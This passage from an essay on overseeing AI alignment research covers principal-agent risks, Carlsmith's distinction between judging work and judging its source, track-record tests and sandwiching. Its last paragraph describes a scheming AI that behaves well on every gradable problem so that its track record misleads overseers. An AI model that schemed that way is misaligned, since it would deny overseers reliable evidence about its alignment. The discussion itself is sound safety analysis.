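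Carlier and Davidson think new models could still show how much AI agents would gain at their principals' expense. They also suggest studying military security, because the case of a ruler killed by his own guards may be closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual case of an employer and a worker. The Red Army's commissars dealt with a version of the threat from a ruler's own guards.

### Judging the work or its source

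In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful than Wentworth. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader can test a physics textbook by working through its arguments, or by asking who wrote it and how others reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a long, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could have invented it, and he should trust it less if the suspect is a brilliant liar.

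Overseers of human researchers can usually assume that the researchers are mostly trying to do good work, so the overseers only have to catch honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this of AI, but they can look for evidence by testing the system on problems they can mark. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark.

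This is Goldman's appeal to track records again, and it has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure how well good behaviour carries over to a task that nobody can judge. Sandwiching experiments have the same limit, because they need a specialist to mark the work.

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems' work is hardest to judge in what he calls conceptual research, where people cannot run an experiment or check a proof and have to reason about the question. He proposes automating the experimental parts of alignment research first, then using that automated research to develop better ways of judging the rest. His plan only needs AI systems as good as the best human researchers, and the work of such systems is easier to judge than that of a far more intelligent one. The cases of the bomb and Lysenko suggest that he is right to start with work that gives clear results,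 provided people are free to report bad results.

Companies also have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, because they want reliable AI researchers in biology and other fields. However, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that a company can eventually tell from its revenue whether it has made its AI more capable, but must rely on fallible people to judge whether the AI is aligned. A drug company can abandon a compound that fails in the laboratory, whereas a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may not learn of the mistake until after release, when it could be too late to correct.

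Carlsmith sets deliberate deception aside for most of this argument. A scheming system could behave well on every problem its overseers can grade, which would make its track record misleading. The overseers would then have to rely much more on judging the research itself, including the parts they understand least.
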